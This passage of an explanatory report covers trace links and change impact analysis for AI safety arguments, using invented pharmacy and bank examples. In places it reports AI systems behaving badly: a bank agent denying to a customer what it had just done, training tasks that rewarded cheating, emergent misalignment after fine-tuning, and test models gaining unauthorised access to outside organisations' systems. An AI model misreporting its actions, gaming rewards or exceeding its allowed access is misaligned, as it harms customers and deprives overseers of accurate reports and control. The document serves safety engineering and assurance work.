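| The whole release | 20 | 10 hours | 12 | 0 | 10 + 1,440 = 1,450 hours |
| Components, such as the prompt or the filter | 60 | 30 hours | 3 | 0 | 30 + 360 = 390 hours |
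| Single sentences and settings | 2,000 | 1,000 hours | 1 | 0.05 | 1,000 + 120 + 400 = 1,520 hours |

The finest links cause the fewest false alarms but still take the most hours overall, partly because of upkeep, which software could reduce, and partly because of missed changes. Among 2,000 links, a few are bound to be absent or wrong, and no broader link exists to catch the change instead. Even if upkeep took no time, the finest links would take 520 hours, against 360 for links to components. If a miss added 2,000 hours, which is not much for a medicine error that reaches customers, the total for the finest links would rise to 5,120.

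In practice, the pharmacy could measure every term except the two that concern misses. Staff notice each false alarm because it wastes an afternoon, but they may never hear about a missed node. A team that adjusts its links by experience will therefore tend to make them too narrow.

### Levels for an AI system

An AI system offers more levels than packages, classes and methods, and they are not all steps on one scale.

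| Link ends at | Pharmacy example | What it is good for | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | "The assistant, release 3" | Catches every change, including additions | Puts the whole argument in doubt each time |
| Component | The system prompt | Leaves claims about other components alone | Does not show whether the component has changed since the test |
| Version of a component | The prompt with SHA-256 `4be1…` | Shows exactly what the evidence covers | Needs someone to confirm it again after an edit |
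| Data slice | 300 training conversations about deliveries | Supports claims about the data | Does not confine the effects of retraining |
| Single training sample | One of those conversations | Answers questions about consent, errors or leaked test questions | Rarely points to a particular claim |
| Test suite | "The dose tests" | Gives readers an overview | Mixes results from different configurations |
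| Evaluation run | `dose-2026-10-26-a` | Ties a figure to one configuration | Puts the whole figure in doubt if one question is faulty |
| Test item | Question 312 and its four answers | Lets staff correct part of a result | Supports very little by itself |

For most claims, a sensible default is to link to the version of each component and to the evaluation run. Finer links are worth adding where something in the system stops a change from spreading.

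*Test sets* are the clearest case for fine links, because the model answers each question in a new conversation. If staff discover that 10 of the 500 dose questions are faulty, they can remove the 40 answers to those questions without affecting the others. If the full set of 2,000 answers had 40 bad ones, and 8 of those came from the faulty questions, staff can correct the rate to 32 out of 1,960, or 1.6%, without rerunning the model. These links need hardly any upkeep, since the harness logs the question IDs automatically.

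*Graders* work similarly. If the pharmacy has separate judge prompts for doses and politeness, it can rewrite the politeness prompt without affecting the 2% claim. If one prompt covers both, any edit may affect both grades.

For *safeguards*, it helps to separate the settings that determine what the filter blocks from those that don't. The 5% result depends on the filter's classifier and threshold, but not on the wording of the apology that customers see when the filter blocks an answer. A link to the whole settings file would raise a false alarm whenever someone edited the apology.

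A tool has code, which runs only when the model calls the tool, and a description, which the model reads in every conversation. If only 60 of the 500 questions led to a stock search, correcting the search code requires repeating 240 answers instead of 2,000. Correcting the description requires repeating all 2,000, because the change may affect which questions lead to a search.

For *prompts*, the program that assembles them has to set the boundary. If every conversation includes the whole prompt, a claim linked to one sentence still depends on the rest, as in the example of "Always answer the customer's question in full". But if the program adds the paragraph on opening hours only when a customer asks about a shop, the transcripts show which answers were generated with it. An edit to that paragraph then need not affect the dose results, as long as the program never adds it for a dose question.

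### Why data slices do not confine retraining

Training data has no boundary of this kind. In symbols, training turns the data *D* and the configuration *c* into weights θ, and the weights turn any input *x* into an answer *y*:

$$\theta = \mathrm{Train}(D, c), \qquad y = f_\theta(x)$$

Replacing 300 of the conversations in *D* and retraining produces a new θ, which the model uses for both deliveries and doses. The problem arises at step 2 of Kokaly and colleagues' procedure, because the weights depend on the changed slice and every evaluation run depends on the weights. The procedure therefore reaches all claims about the model's behaviour, no matter how fine the data slices are.

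Safety claims often concern rare failures, and a small side effect of training can greatly change how often those failures occur. Training on deliveries may mostly change answers about deliveries, which is a good reason to test those answers first. But if it also made the model slightly more forthcoming, so that it named a dose in 3% of cases instead of 2%, the pharmacy's top figure would rise from 1 to 1.5 in 1,000.

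Research since 2025 has found much larger side effects. Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of insecure code and found harmful behaviour far outside programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 6,000 such examples are enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. A link from the code examples only to claims about programming would have missed these effects.

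In a control from the same experiment, the researchers presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. So even an accurate label for a data slice, such as "insecure code, 6,000 examples", does not predict how far the effect will spread, because the spread also depends on how the code is framed.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these failures can occur even when the fine-tuning data is only a small fraction of everything the model has learned from. In the experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. A developer who reviews each slice of the data separately could find a little bad data in every one, dismiss it each time, and end up with a worse model than if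 all the bad data had been in one slice.

There is also evidence that four unrelated kinds of bad data cause broad misalignment through the same small set of directions in the model's internal activations. These directions existed before the fine-tuning and are interpreted in the paper as a persona. Removing them from the activations throughout training lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. A developer with access to the activations could therefore measure whether a new round of training pushes the model towards this persona, and link a claim to that measurement. The measurement would be a more informative end point than the data slice, though it would cover only this side effect.

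These experiments used deliberately bad data, so they don't show how often an ordinary update, such as training on 300 polite delivery conversations, changes unrelated behaviour. For change impact analysis, the possibility of such a change is enough to justify a *recheck* mark, which means that the old evidence no longer settles a claim, not that the claim has become false. After retraining, all claims about the model's behaviour should get this mark, but the filter's own 5% result can stand because it did not involve the model.

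Links to data slices are still useful for claims about the data itself. If the pharmacy claims that its training examples cover every type of medicine, a domain coverage model and its links show which part of the claim fails when someone removes a slice. The links also help to find every model trained on a faulty batch, but they don't justify skipping tests.

### Records of single samples

It is possible to go all the way down to individual samples. FG-Trac, which *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* introduced in January 2026, attaches to a training program and keeps five kinds of log:

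- a pseudonym for the person or subject behind each sample, computed with SHA-256
- the sample's role, such as training, validation or test
- for models that combine several kinds of input, how much attention the model paid to each kind
- scores for how much a training sample helped or hindered the model on another sample
- the times, costs, model versions and main events of training

It combines the logs in a Merkle tree and publishes the top fingerprint on a blockchain, so that nobody can secretly edit them later.

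The influence score is the part that comes closest to answering what a sample *did*. It uses gradients. The gradient for a sample has one number per weight, which tells how much the model's error on that sample would grow if the weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If two samples have similar gradients, a training step on one also reduces the error on the other. FG-Trac saves the model at several checkpoints *C* during training, and computes

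$$I(a \rightarrow b) = \sum_{c \in C} g_c(a) \cdot g_c(b)$$

where *a* is the training sample, *b* the sample it may influence, and $g_c$ the gradient at checkpoint *c*. The dot means multiplying the two numbers for each weight and adding up the results. In a model with only two weights, the gradients at the first checkpoint might be (2, 1) and (1, 3), which contributes 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. At the second they might be (1, −1) and (1, 2), which contributes −1. The score is 4, so on balance the training sample helped.

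In a test with 60,000 small pictures, one picture of a deer had scores between 8.85 and 12.14 for the other deer it helped most, and around −1.6 for some frogs, cats and horses. This is reassuring, but it is only one picture's result.

The overhead varied widely between models:

| Model and data | Time per pass through the data, without and with FG-Trac | Size of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network, 60,000 pictures | 9.31 and 9.47 seconds (under 2% more) | 1.2 GB |
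| Graph network, brain scans of 871 people | 0.53 and 1.31 seconds (2.48 times) | 1.1 GB |
| Graph network, brain scans of 582 people | 0.28 and 0.83 seconds (2.93 times) | 0.48 GB |

Accuracy stayed almost the same in all three cases, as did prediction time for the graph networks. All of these models are far smaller than a language model. The computation needed for the scores grows with the product of the numbers of checkpoints, training samples, influenced samples and weights. With 10 million training samples and the pharmacy's 500 dose questions, FG-Trac would have to score 5 billion pairs at each checkpoint, and each score would involve every weight in the model. It also requires access to the gradients, which API customers don't have.

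The scores link a training sample to another sample, not to a claim, so even with unlimited computing power, someone would first have to choose test questions that represent the claim. A claim about rare failures is hard to represent with a few questions. Someone would also have to decide which scores are large enough to matter. Thousands of bad examples can together change a model even when each has only a slight effect, so a threshold that looks reasonable for one sample could exclude the whole group.

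Totals are no easier to interpret. For one participant in the brain-scan data, FG-Trac reported a positive influence on 22 people, a negative influence on 36, and a net score of about 7,487. The paper deliberately draws no conclusions about diagnoses from such scores. The participant learns that the model used the scan, when it last did so, and that nobody has altered the record since. This helps answer questions about consent, but it doesn't show which claim to recheck if the participant withdraws.

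Sample records do point to a particular claim when a test question appears in the training data. If the training data included one of the 500 dose questions with its correct answer, the model's answer to that question is weak evidence, and the links lead from the question to one evaluation run and the 2% claim. FG-Trac's log of roles could help find such leaks, but it identifies samples by the person they came from, so a copy of the question under another name would get a different pseudonym. A fingerprint of the question's text would match the copy, but not a paraphrase.

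## Four changes to an AI agent traced to the claims they touch

The pharmacy's assistant mainly answers questions. An AI agent also takes actions for its user, so its safety argument involves more parts and more claims. The following example is invented, including all the hours given. A bank wants a support agent to look up customers' records, answer their questions and prepare payments. A provider hosts the agent's base model, which the bank has fine-tuned on support conversations.

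The bank's argument has ten nodes: five claims (G), four items of evidence (E) and one assumption (A) behind the whole argument.

| Node | Content | Rests on | Trace links | Hours to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | The agent is safe to deploy | G1, G2, G3 | – | 1 |
| G1 | It does not disclose other customers' data | E1, G4 | – | 1 |
| G2 | It makes no payment without confirmation | E2 | – | 1 |
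| G3 | It does not help with fraud | E3, G4 | – | 1 |
| G4 | The judge model is accurate enough | E4 | – | 1 |
| E1 | Disclosure test | – | Base model, fine-tuning data, system prompt, harness, judge, disclosure test set, retrieval access settings | 8 |
| E2 | Test of the payment gate | – | Payment-gate code | 2 |
| E3 | Fraud test | – | Base model, fine-tuning data, system prompt, harness, judge, fraud test set | 6 |
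| E4 | Comparison of the judge with human graders | – | Judge | 20 |
| A1 | Users are authenticated | – | Login configuration | 1 |

Rechecking everything takes 42 hours. Almost half of that goes on E4, because people have to grade answers by hand.

### Why the links end where they do

The payment gate is ordinary code between the agent and the bank's payment system. The agent drafts a payment, the customer confirms the amount and recipient, and the gate sends the money only if the draft matches what the customer confirmed. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement in 120 simulated customer-service tasks. Since the model cannot send a payment itself, E2 needs to test only the gate's code.

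E1 and E3 test the agent, so they depend on both the model and its *harness* (the agent's scaffolding, not the program that runs a test). Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open-weight models through the same 156 cases in a simulated retail bank, using five harnesses. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second call to the same model reviewed its actions, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. Another model's results varied by only 1.9 points. The bank cannot tell in advance how much a change of harness will affect its own model, so it needs new tests for each new harness.

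The bank ran E1 and E3 with a *stub* in place of the payment tool. The stub accepted the agent's requests without running the gate or moving money. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives the usual reasons for this, including the risk of changing real customers' data. E1 and E3 therefore need no link to the gate's code, but they depend on the stub, which the bank counts as part of the harness. Stubs can be faulty in ways that are hard to notice. In a sandbox described in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a query with a misspelled field name returned the entire database, and the agent treated the results as filtered. This and three similar faults invalidated six pilot runs, and the researchers discarded another forty-five.

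### The results of both sets of links

For comparison, a second set of links joins each of the ten nodes only to "the release", the numbered package that the bank puts into service. The release contains the fine-tuned weights, the system prompt, the harness and the gate. It excludes the judge because customers never use it, and the base model because it stays on the provider's servers.

| Change | Separate links mark | Hours | Release links mark | Hours |
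|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning data | E1, E3, G1, G3, G0 | 17 | All 10 nodes | 42 |
| Edited judge prompt | E1, E3, E4, G1, G3, G4, G0 | 38 | None, 7 missed | 0 |
| Rewritten payment gate | E2, G2, G0 | 4 | All 10 nodes | 42 |
| Provider silently replaces the base model | E1, E3, G1, G3, G0, if someone detects the change | 17 | None, 5 missed | 0 |
| **Total** | **No misses** | **76** | **12 misses** | **84** |

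The marks follow the upward search that Kokaly and colleagues describe, and every marked node counts as a recheck.

### New fine-tuning data

Staff start at the changed data and follow the links to E1 and E3, then up to G1 and G3, and finally to G0. The work takes 8 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 17 hours. With the release links, they would spend another 25 hours on the gate, the judge and the login.

New support conversations are enough reason to repeat a disclosure test, because training on this kind of data can make a model worse at keeping personal information private. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 3,000 examples from real customer-support conversations, which they chose as ordinary training data without deliberate privacy violations. The models' scores on a test of when to share personal information fell by 17.1% and 18.9%. Training on school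 maths problems caused almost no drop.

Scores on a separate test of malicious tasks changed by at most 2%. If the bank's agent reacted the same way, its E3 result might barely change while its E1 result got worse. Staff with little time should therefore repeat E1 first, but a good result on one test cannot replace running the other.

### An edited judge prompt

The link to "the judge" includes its prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats the model and prompt together as the judge, because two prompts with the same meaning led to different majority verdicts on several questions. When the bank edits the prompt, staff follow the links to E1, E3 and E4, then to G1, G3 and G4, and finally to G0.

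In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge model grade the same stored answers using twelve differently worded prompts that shared the same definition of harm. The share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for one tested model but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for another. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge with a modified prompt reached the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations. An edit to the judge's prompt may well be harmless, but the bank has to grade the answers again to find out.

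Regrading shows how much the result changed, but not which version is right. Zhang could not determine this either, because there were no human grades to compare with. The bank needs E4 for this, and E4 should measure more than overall accuracy, because wrongly passed runs are the most serious errors for a safety claim. In *CXBench*, the judge agreed with a human expert on 106 of 120 runs (88%), but Yu, Zhang and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that the expert failed 10 of the 33 runs the judge passed.

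The 38-hour estimate is probably too high because it includes rerunning E1 and E3 from scratch, and staff only need to regrade the stored answers. Inspect saves the new grades in a new file by default (UK AISI, *Scoring Workflow*), so the evidence node needs a link to that file. Regrading can be very cheap. The project in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) made 5,757 calls for $2.71. If regrading E1 and E3 took an hour each, the change would take 26 hours instead of 38.

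The human work in E4 is harder to reduce. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each spent about six hours grading answers, although they only had to compare them with known correct answers. The bank could reuse its old human grades if the grading rule is unchanged. But if staff used the graded answers to improve the prompt, the judge will seem more accurate than it is on new answers.

### A rewritten payment gate

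Staff trace the gate's code to E2, G2 and G0, which takes four hours. The release links add 38 hours of unnecessary work, including 20 for the judge, which plays no part in E2.

E2 is worth the two hours because a gate can block actions it should allow as well as allow actions it should block. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules for such gates, and an automatic check had to repair or reject 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. One rule required authentication before any action, which blocked the tools that authenticate a customer. In another test, a rule was weaker than the policy behind it and let an attacker's calendar entry through. E2 therefore needs to include payments that the gate should allow as well as payments that it should stop.

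E2 also has to check the payments themselves, because the agent's account of them may be wrong. In about a quarter of the rule violations in Huyut's simulated bank, the agent denied to the customer what it had just done. For example, it cancelled a loan agreement after the deadline and then said it was too late to cancel.

Staff can leave E1 and E3 alone only while the payment tool looks the same to the agent. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) defends stubs on the grounds that they have the same interface as the real service, but acknowledges that real interfaces change over time. If the new gate requires an extra field or returns a new kind of refusal, the old stub no longer represents it, and the agent may behave differently. The bank then has to update the stub and recheck seven nodes, which takes 20 hours. The links from E1 and E3 to the harness should therefore include the condition that the tool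 still looks the same to the agent.

### A base model that changes without notice

When the provider replaces the base model, the same five nodes are affected as for new fine-tuning data. But nobody at the bank has changed anything, so the release number stays the same and the release links mark none of these nodes. The separate links don't detect the change either, so staff can use them to find what to recheck only if someone notices the change.

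*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that developers and regulators tend to assume that a fixed model version stays the same, although third parties rarely check. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. One provider confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

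Their method looks for short prompts on which two first words are so nearly tied that the model produces both, even at temperature zero. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. They sampled up to five such prompts per model 50 times at the start, then three times a day. For the inexpensive models they monitored, hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per model per year, which is very little compared with 17 hours of rechecking. In a wider search, however, about a fifth of the services had no suitable prompts.

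### What the separate links saved

The separate links saved only eight hours in total. They avoided 63 hours of work on false alarms after the new data and the rewritten gate, but after the other two changes they added 55 hours of necessary work that the release links had missed. There are also 16 separate links to maintain, compared with 10 release links.

Their main benefit was preventing missed nodes. With the release links, the bank would have kept relying on G1 and G3 after both the judge and the model had changed. The 12 missed nodes come from only two changes, but either change could leave a false claim in the argument.

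The misses occurred partly because the release left out the judge and the base model. If all ten nodes were linked instead to a manifest that included both, and the bank detected the provider's change, every change would mark every node, for a total of 168 hours and no misses. The separate links save 92 hours compared with that approach.

### A link that is too fine

Now suppose staff divide the fine-tuning data into slices by subject. They link E1 only to the slice about account enquiries, since that is where customers' data appears. Later, the bank rewrites the slice of replies to customers in distress to make the agent sound warmer.

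E3 is still linked to the whole dataset, so staff recheck E3, G3 and G0 in 8 hours instead of 17. They don't recheck E1 or G1, although retraining has changed the model tested in E1. Rechecking G0 does little to catch this, because G1 is still listed as valid.

This could easily hide a problem. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on conversations about emotional situations, their privacy scores fell by 24.3% and 20.4%, more than with customer-support data. Programming examples that print a program's internal variables lowered the scores by about 20%, though they contain no conversations. These results extend the earlier evidence of damage from deliberately bad data to data that looks harmless.

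Kokaly and colleagues allow finer links only if together they cover at least everything the coarser link covered. To meet this condition, E1 would need a link to every slice. A change to any slice would then mark E1, as it would with a single link to the whole dataset, so the finer links would save no work.

### Which results depend on the invented numbers

The structure of the argument and its links determines which nodes are marked or missed, regardless of the hours. The eight-hour saving, however, depends mostly on how long E4 takes. If E4 took 12 hours instead of 20, both sets of links would require 68 hours of work, and if it took less than 12, the separate links would require more work than the other set.

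The result also depends on the mix of changes. The example has one of each, but if the bank rewrote its gate ten times and changed nothing else, the separate links would require 40 hours of work and the release links 420.

The example also assumes that E4 depends only on the judge, which is doubtful. People compared the judge's grades with their own on answers from the old model, and a new model may write differently. Zhang cites research in which small changes in the style of harmful answers increased the share that a judge missed, by up to 24 percentage points. If E4 does depend on the model, the separate links also miss E4 and G4 whenever the fine-tuning data or the base model changes. Adding these links would raise the total for the separate links from 76 to 118 hours, well above the 84 hours for the release links. The bank could reduce the hours by having people grade a small sample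 of the new model's answers first, and repeating all of E4 only if the judge does worse on them.

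## Why trace links decay in machine-learning projects

In the bank's example, every recorded link was still correct when a change arrived. In a real project, links soon become incorrect because people keep changing the items they connect, and some of the resulting failures are hard to notice.

### Four ways a link can fail

| Failure | What happened | Example from the pharmacy | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
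| Broken | The target is gone | The provider retires `example-4-20260903`, so nobody can run the tested model again | Anyone who follows the link gets an error |
| Shifted | The name now leads to different content | A colleague corrects ten dose questions and saves them under the old file name | The link opens normally, and only a comparison of fingerprints reveals the change |
| Outdated | The target is intact but no longer describes the system in use | The October log is unchanged, but the website has had a new system prompt since November | The link opens and the fingerprint matches, so somebody has to compare the configuration in the log with the live one |
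| Missing | Nobody ever recorded the dependency | Multiplying the two error rates is valid only with streaming off, but no link leads to that setting | There is nothing to open, so people may notice only when something goes wrong |

A nightly script that opens every link finds only the broken ones, unless it also compares fingerprints, in which case it finds the shifted ones too. An outdated link passes both checks because its target hasn't changed. The October log, for example, is still an accurate record of the October test. The website has changed since then, but the link connects only the evidence node and its log, so neither check detects the change.

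Fixed identifiers prevent shifted links but not outdated ones. A link to `prompt.txt` by name always opens the current system prompt, which may not be the one that staff tested. Adding the fingerprint `4be1…` makes the link identify the tested prompt, but that prompt may not be the one in use. The fingerprint is still the better choice because a reviewer who has the tested prompt can compare it with the live one, though someone has to know that the comparison is needed.

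### Decay in ordinary software

Links between requirements and code have the same problem. *Enabling Automated Traceability Maintenance through the Upkeep of Traceability Relations* (Mäder, Gotel and Philippow, 2009) describes tracing as painstaking to set up and its decay as "almost instantaneous".

Mona Rahimi and Jane Cleland-Huang explain in the volume by Antoniol and colleagues that a change to the code, design or requirements can make a correct link wrong, create a dependency that has no link yet, or do both. They add that outdated links invalidate the safety cases that rely on them. This is a little too strong, since a safety claim may still be true after its link becomes outdated, but the reviewer has lost the recorded reason for believing it.

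It is less certain how much of a burden all this is. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 63 studies in *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* and concluded that the main benefit of tracing is easier change management and the main burden is creating and maintaining the links. They also concluded that strong evidence from industry is still lacking.

The best recent evidence on practitioners' views comes from *Why don't we trace?* (Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz, 2023), which surveyed 55 practitioners in 13 countries and interviewed 14. Of those surveyed, 80% agreed that cost is the main obstacle to better tracing, but only 37% thought that the costs outweigh the benefits. Participants rated a ready-made statement rather than choosing from a list of obstacles, so the 80% doesn't show that cost matters more than, say, unclear responsibilities. Among participants who build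 safety-critical systems, 66% described their tracing as mostly ad hoc, compared with 48% of the others, although a gap this size could be due to chance in such a small sample.

Teams that put off recording trace links often cannot reconstruct them later. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes how an investigation of quality problems at a company failed because links between artifacts were missing. Reconstructing the links from the existing artifacts took a lot of time and was impossible in most cases.

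### What machine learning adds

*Many experiments leave no record.* Developers of AI systems learn what works largely by trial and error. A pharmacy employee might test twenty wordings of the system prompt in an afternoon, keep the best one and delete the rest. One product owner told Ruiz and colleagues that planned features are fairly easy to trace back to their origin, but fixes that come up along the way have "zero traceability". Prompt changes usually come up along the way too.

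The deleted attempts change how a reviewer should interpret the surviving result. Suppose all twenty wordings have a true failure rate of 3%, and the employee tests each on 500 answers. Any one wording has only about an 11% chance of scoring 2% or lower by luck, but there is about a 91% chance that at least one of the twenty will. If the evidence node links only to the best run, a reviewer sees a 2% failure rate and has no reason to doubt it.

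*People overwrite data in place.* Developers usually keep code in Git, which preserves the old version when they commit a new one. A test set may start as a spreadsheet on a shared drive, where saving a correction can destroy the previous version. A recorded fingerprint shows that the file has changed but can't recover the old questions. The harness can limit the damage for a test set by copying every question into its log. Training data is usually far too large for that, so the version used to train the model is lost unless someone stored a separate copy.

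The parts of a machine-learning system are hard to change in isolation. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". They were describing models that weigh many input signals, where retraining after one signal changes may adjust the weights of all the others. The same problem now extends to prompts, tools and judges, many of which belong to other companies.

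The number of dependencies determines how quickly a result becomes outdated. The bank's disclosure test depended on seven artifacts. If each had a 10% chance of changing in any given month, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were still the same would be

$$0.9^7 \approx 48\%$$

after one month and about 11% after three. A result that depended on a single artifact would still have a 73% chance of being current after three months. The 10% is invented but not extravagant, given that Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 hosted models within 23 days.

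*Providers can also replace a judge model without changing its name.* This is particularly confusing when staff compare two runs. Suppose the pharmacy's failure rate falls from 2% to 1.5% after someone revises the prompt. If the provider replaced the judge between the runs, the drop may come from more lenient grading. Staff would have no reason to suspect this from the logs, because both list the same judge name.

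*The software around the model changes between releases.* An update to the harness, such as Inspect's change to how it grades exponents, can alter a score even when the model stays the same. Training software can cause larger unexpected changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some training runs accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, much as Google did with its penalty for shortcuts. Staff traced this to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the training tasks, and found other problems that had built up in messy code. A safety argument that relies on reading a model's reasoning can therefore lose its main assumption without anyone at the company deciding to change anything.

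*Safety staff and developers use different tools.* Wohlrab, Knauss and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative traceability management*, note that links are hard to use and maintain when artifacts change constantly and the work is distributed. In the 15 industrial projects they studied, people struggled to collaborate across team and tool boundaries. One product owner interviewed by Ruiz and colleagues was training two new colleagues for the same role who, a month into the job, still ran into missing access rights every day. Other interviewees mentioned firewalls between tools and outside documents that their tools had no permission to open.

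In an AI project, the safety argument may be a document or a GSN diagram, while the developers work in Git and an experiment tracker. A new training run appears in the tracker within seconds, but the safety argument doesn't reflect it until somebody remembers to report it.

*Releases come faster than reviews.* Anthropic's training tasks are the best-documented example. Its models train on automatically scored tasks, and a flawed task can reward cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them, because a person had to decide on each one that the automatic review flagged. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month, and in that time flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

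Extra warnings alone would not have solved the problem. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer. Reviewers can easily dismiss correct flags on trace links too. If the bank's changes require 24 hours of rechecking a week and its staff have only 20, after half a year they will be 104 hours behind and tempted to dismiss a few flags without looking.

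### Test machines that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems, and runs these tests without the safeguards it puts on its public models. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the tests are properly contained. A safety argument for the testing would therefore include the claim that running the model this way is safe and the assumption that the test machines are offline.

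In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some tests built by an outside partner, Irregular, ran on machines with internet access. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were connected because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither company knew about the connection. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

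| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest of the four incidents takes place |
| April | The earliest of the other three takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of an isolated test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own cybersecurity tests and stops running them the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
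| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its findings on all four |

The false assumption went unnoticed for about seven months after the January incident and about three months after the April one. Staff started looking only because another company had reported an accident of its own, and they found the first three incidents in one day.

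A trace link to the prompt would not have helped, because the prompt only described the network. The link would have opened, its fingerprint would have matched, and the prompt's wording would have agreed exactly with the assumption. But the assumption's truth depended on the network configuration of the test machines, and no checked link led there. Anthropic later wrote that it had largely relied on that configuration as a single layer of defence, and had also needed a process for verifying that a test environment was sealed.

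This was a missing link, though perhaps not a case of decay. Anthropic attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration, not to a later change to a correct setting. If the machines were online from the beginning, a tool that flags links when something changes would have flagged nothing. Someone has to check the actual configuration once before it makes sense to monitor it for changes.

The missing link also made the search harder. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used for the search missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access,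 such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity.

If each run had been linked to a measurement of its network access, a simple query could have replaced most of this work. The same query would have returned the wrong answer if the runs had been linked to their *intended* configuration. Anthropic could still reconstruct what had happened because it had kept the transcripts.

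Anthropic's first report is an example of how a link becomes outdated. In July the company counted three incidents and considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. By September it had counted four and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. A safety argument that cites the July report for the number or cause of the incidents has an outdated link, even though the page still opens.

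### Incentives or tools

Some practitioners think trace links decay because the people who maintain them rarely benefit from them. Others blame the tools, which leave too much manual work.

One explanation for why trace links decay is that developers have little incentive to maintain them. A product owner told Ruiz and colleagues, "The people who experience the benefits are not the people who pay the costs". The benefits also come late. Participants in the workshop recorded by Antoniol and colleagues noted that a developer who uses GitHub or the issue tracker Jira benefits immediately, for example by closing an issue, whereas tracing may bring no benefit until certification. A project manager told Ruiz and colleagues that in safety-critical work, no manager would at first blame a team for skipping tracing, and the gap would become obvious only at the safety assessment.

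Tools may also be to blame. One interviewee links related items by copying web addresses from card to card. Another tried automatic links between requirements and tests, but gave up because too many were false. However, 58% of the survey participants disagreed that tracing tools are too complex, and many interviewees prefer to adapt the tools they already have. The product owner who complained about the incentives thought the company's software supported any link one could want, but somebody still had to create the links by hand, and the developers didn't regard that as their job.

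The pharmacy's invented figures for links to components show how the two explanations fit together. Maintaining 60 links took 30 hours a year, and the pharmacy saved 1,060 hours in total compared with linking to whole releases. If the developers do the upkeep and the safety staff do the rechecking, the developers spend 30 hours and gain nothing. If a better tool cut the upkeep from half an hour to three minutes per link, the developers would still gain nothing, but they would spend only three hours, which a manager could reasonably require.

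Tools probably matter most for links between artifacts, because a harness can automatically record which model and test set went into a run, without anyone needing a motive to maintain the record. Links from claims and assumptions depend more on incentives, because a person has to think about what could make a claim false, usually for the benefit of someone else months later.

Neither explanation fits the Anthropic case very well. The company had strong reasons to keep its test machines offline. In April it had made security a company-wide priority and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By Anthropic's own account, this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company didn't lack tools either, since a single command can do a basic test of whether a machine can reach the internet. Each company could assume that the other had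 dealt with internet access. Unclear responsibility is a common complaint in tracing generally. In the survey by Ruiz and colleagues, 63% of respondents saw a need for better communication about who is responsible for tracing.

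## Keeping links current by prevention, detection and repair

A team can work around weak incentives and unclear responsibilities by making neglected links block developers' work. Compilers already do this for code. If someone deletes a function that other code calls, the program won't build, so someone soon fixes the calls.

### Links that break the build

*ReqToCode*, from March 2026, extends this to requirements. A program reads the requirements from wherever the team manages them, such as Jira, and generates a named code element for each one. Developers refer to that element in the code that implements the requirement and in the tests that check it. The paper's example is a vehicle component that validates sensor data. One of its requirements, SWR-102, is to reject stale readings, and the references to it go through three stages:

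1. While SWR-102 is active, code that refers to it compiles normally.
2. When the team marks SWR-102 as deprecated, because another component will take over the check, the code still compiles, but developers see a warning wherever it refers to SWR-102.
3. After a grace period that the team chooses, the program deletes the element, and every remaining reference makes the build fail.

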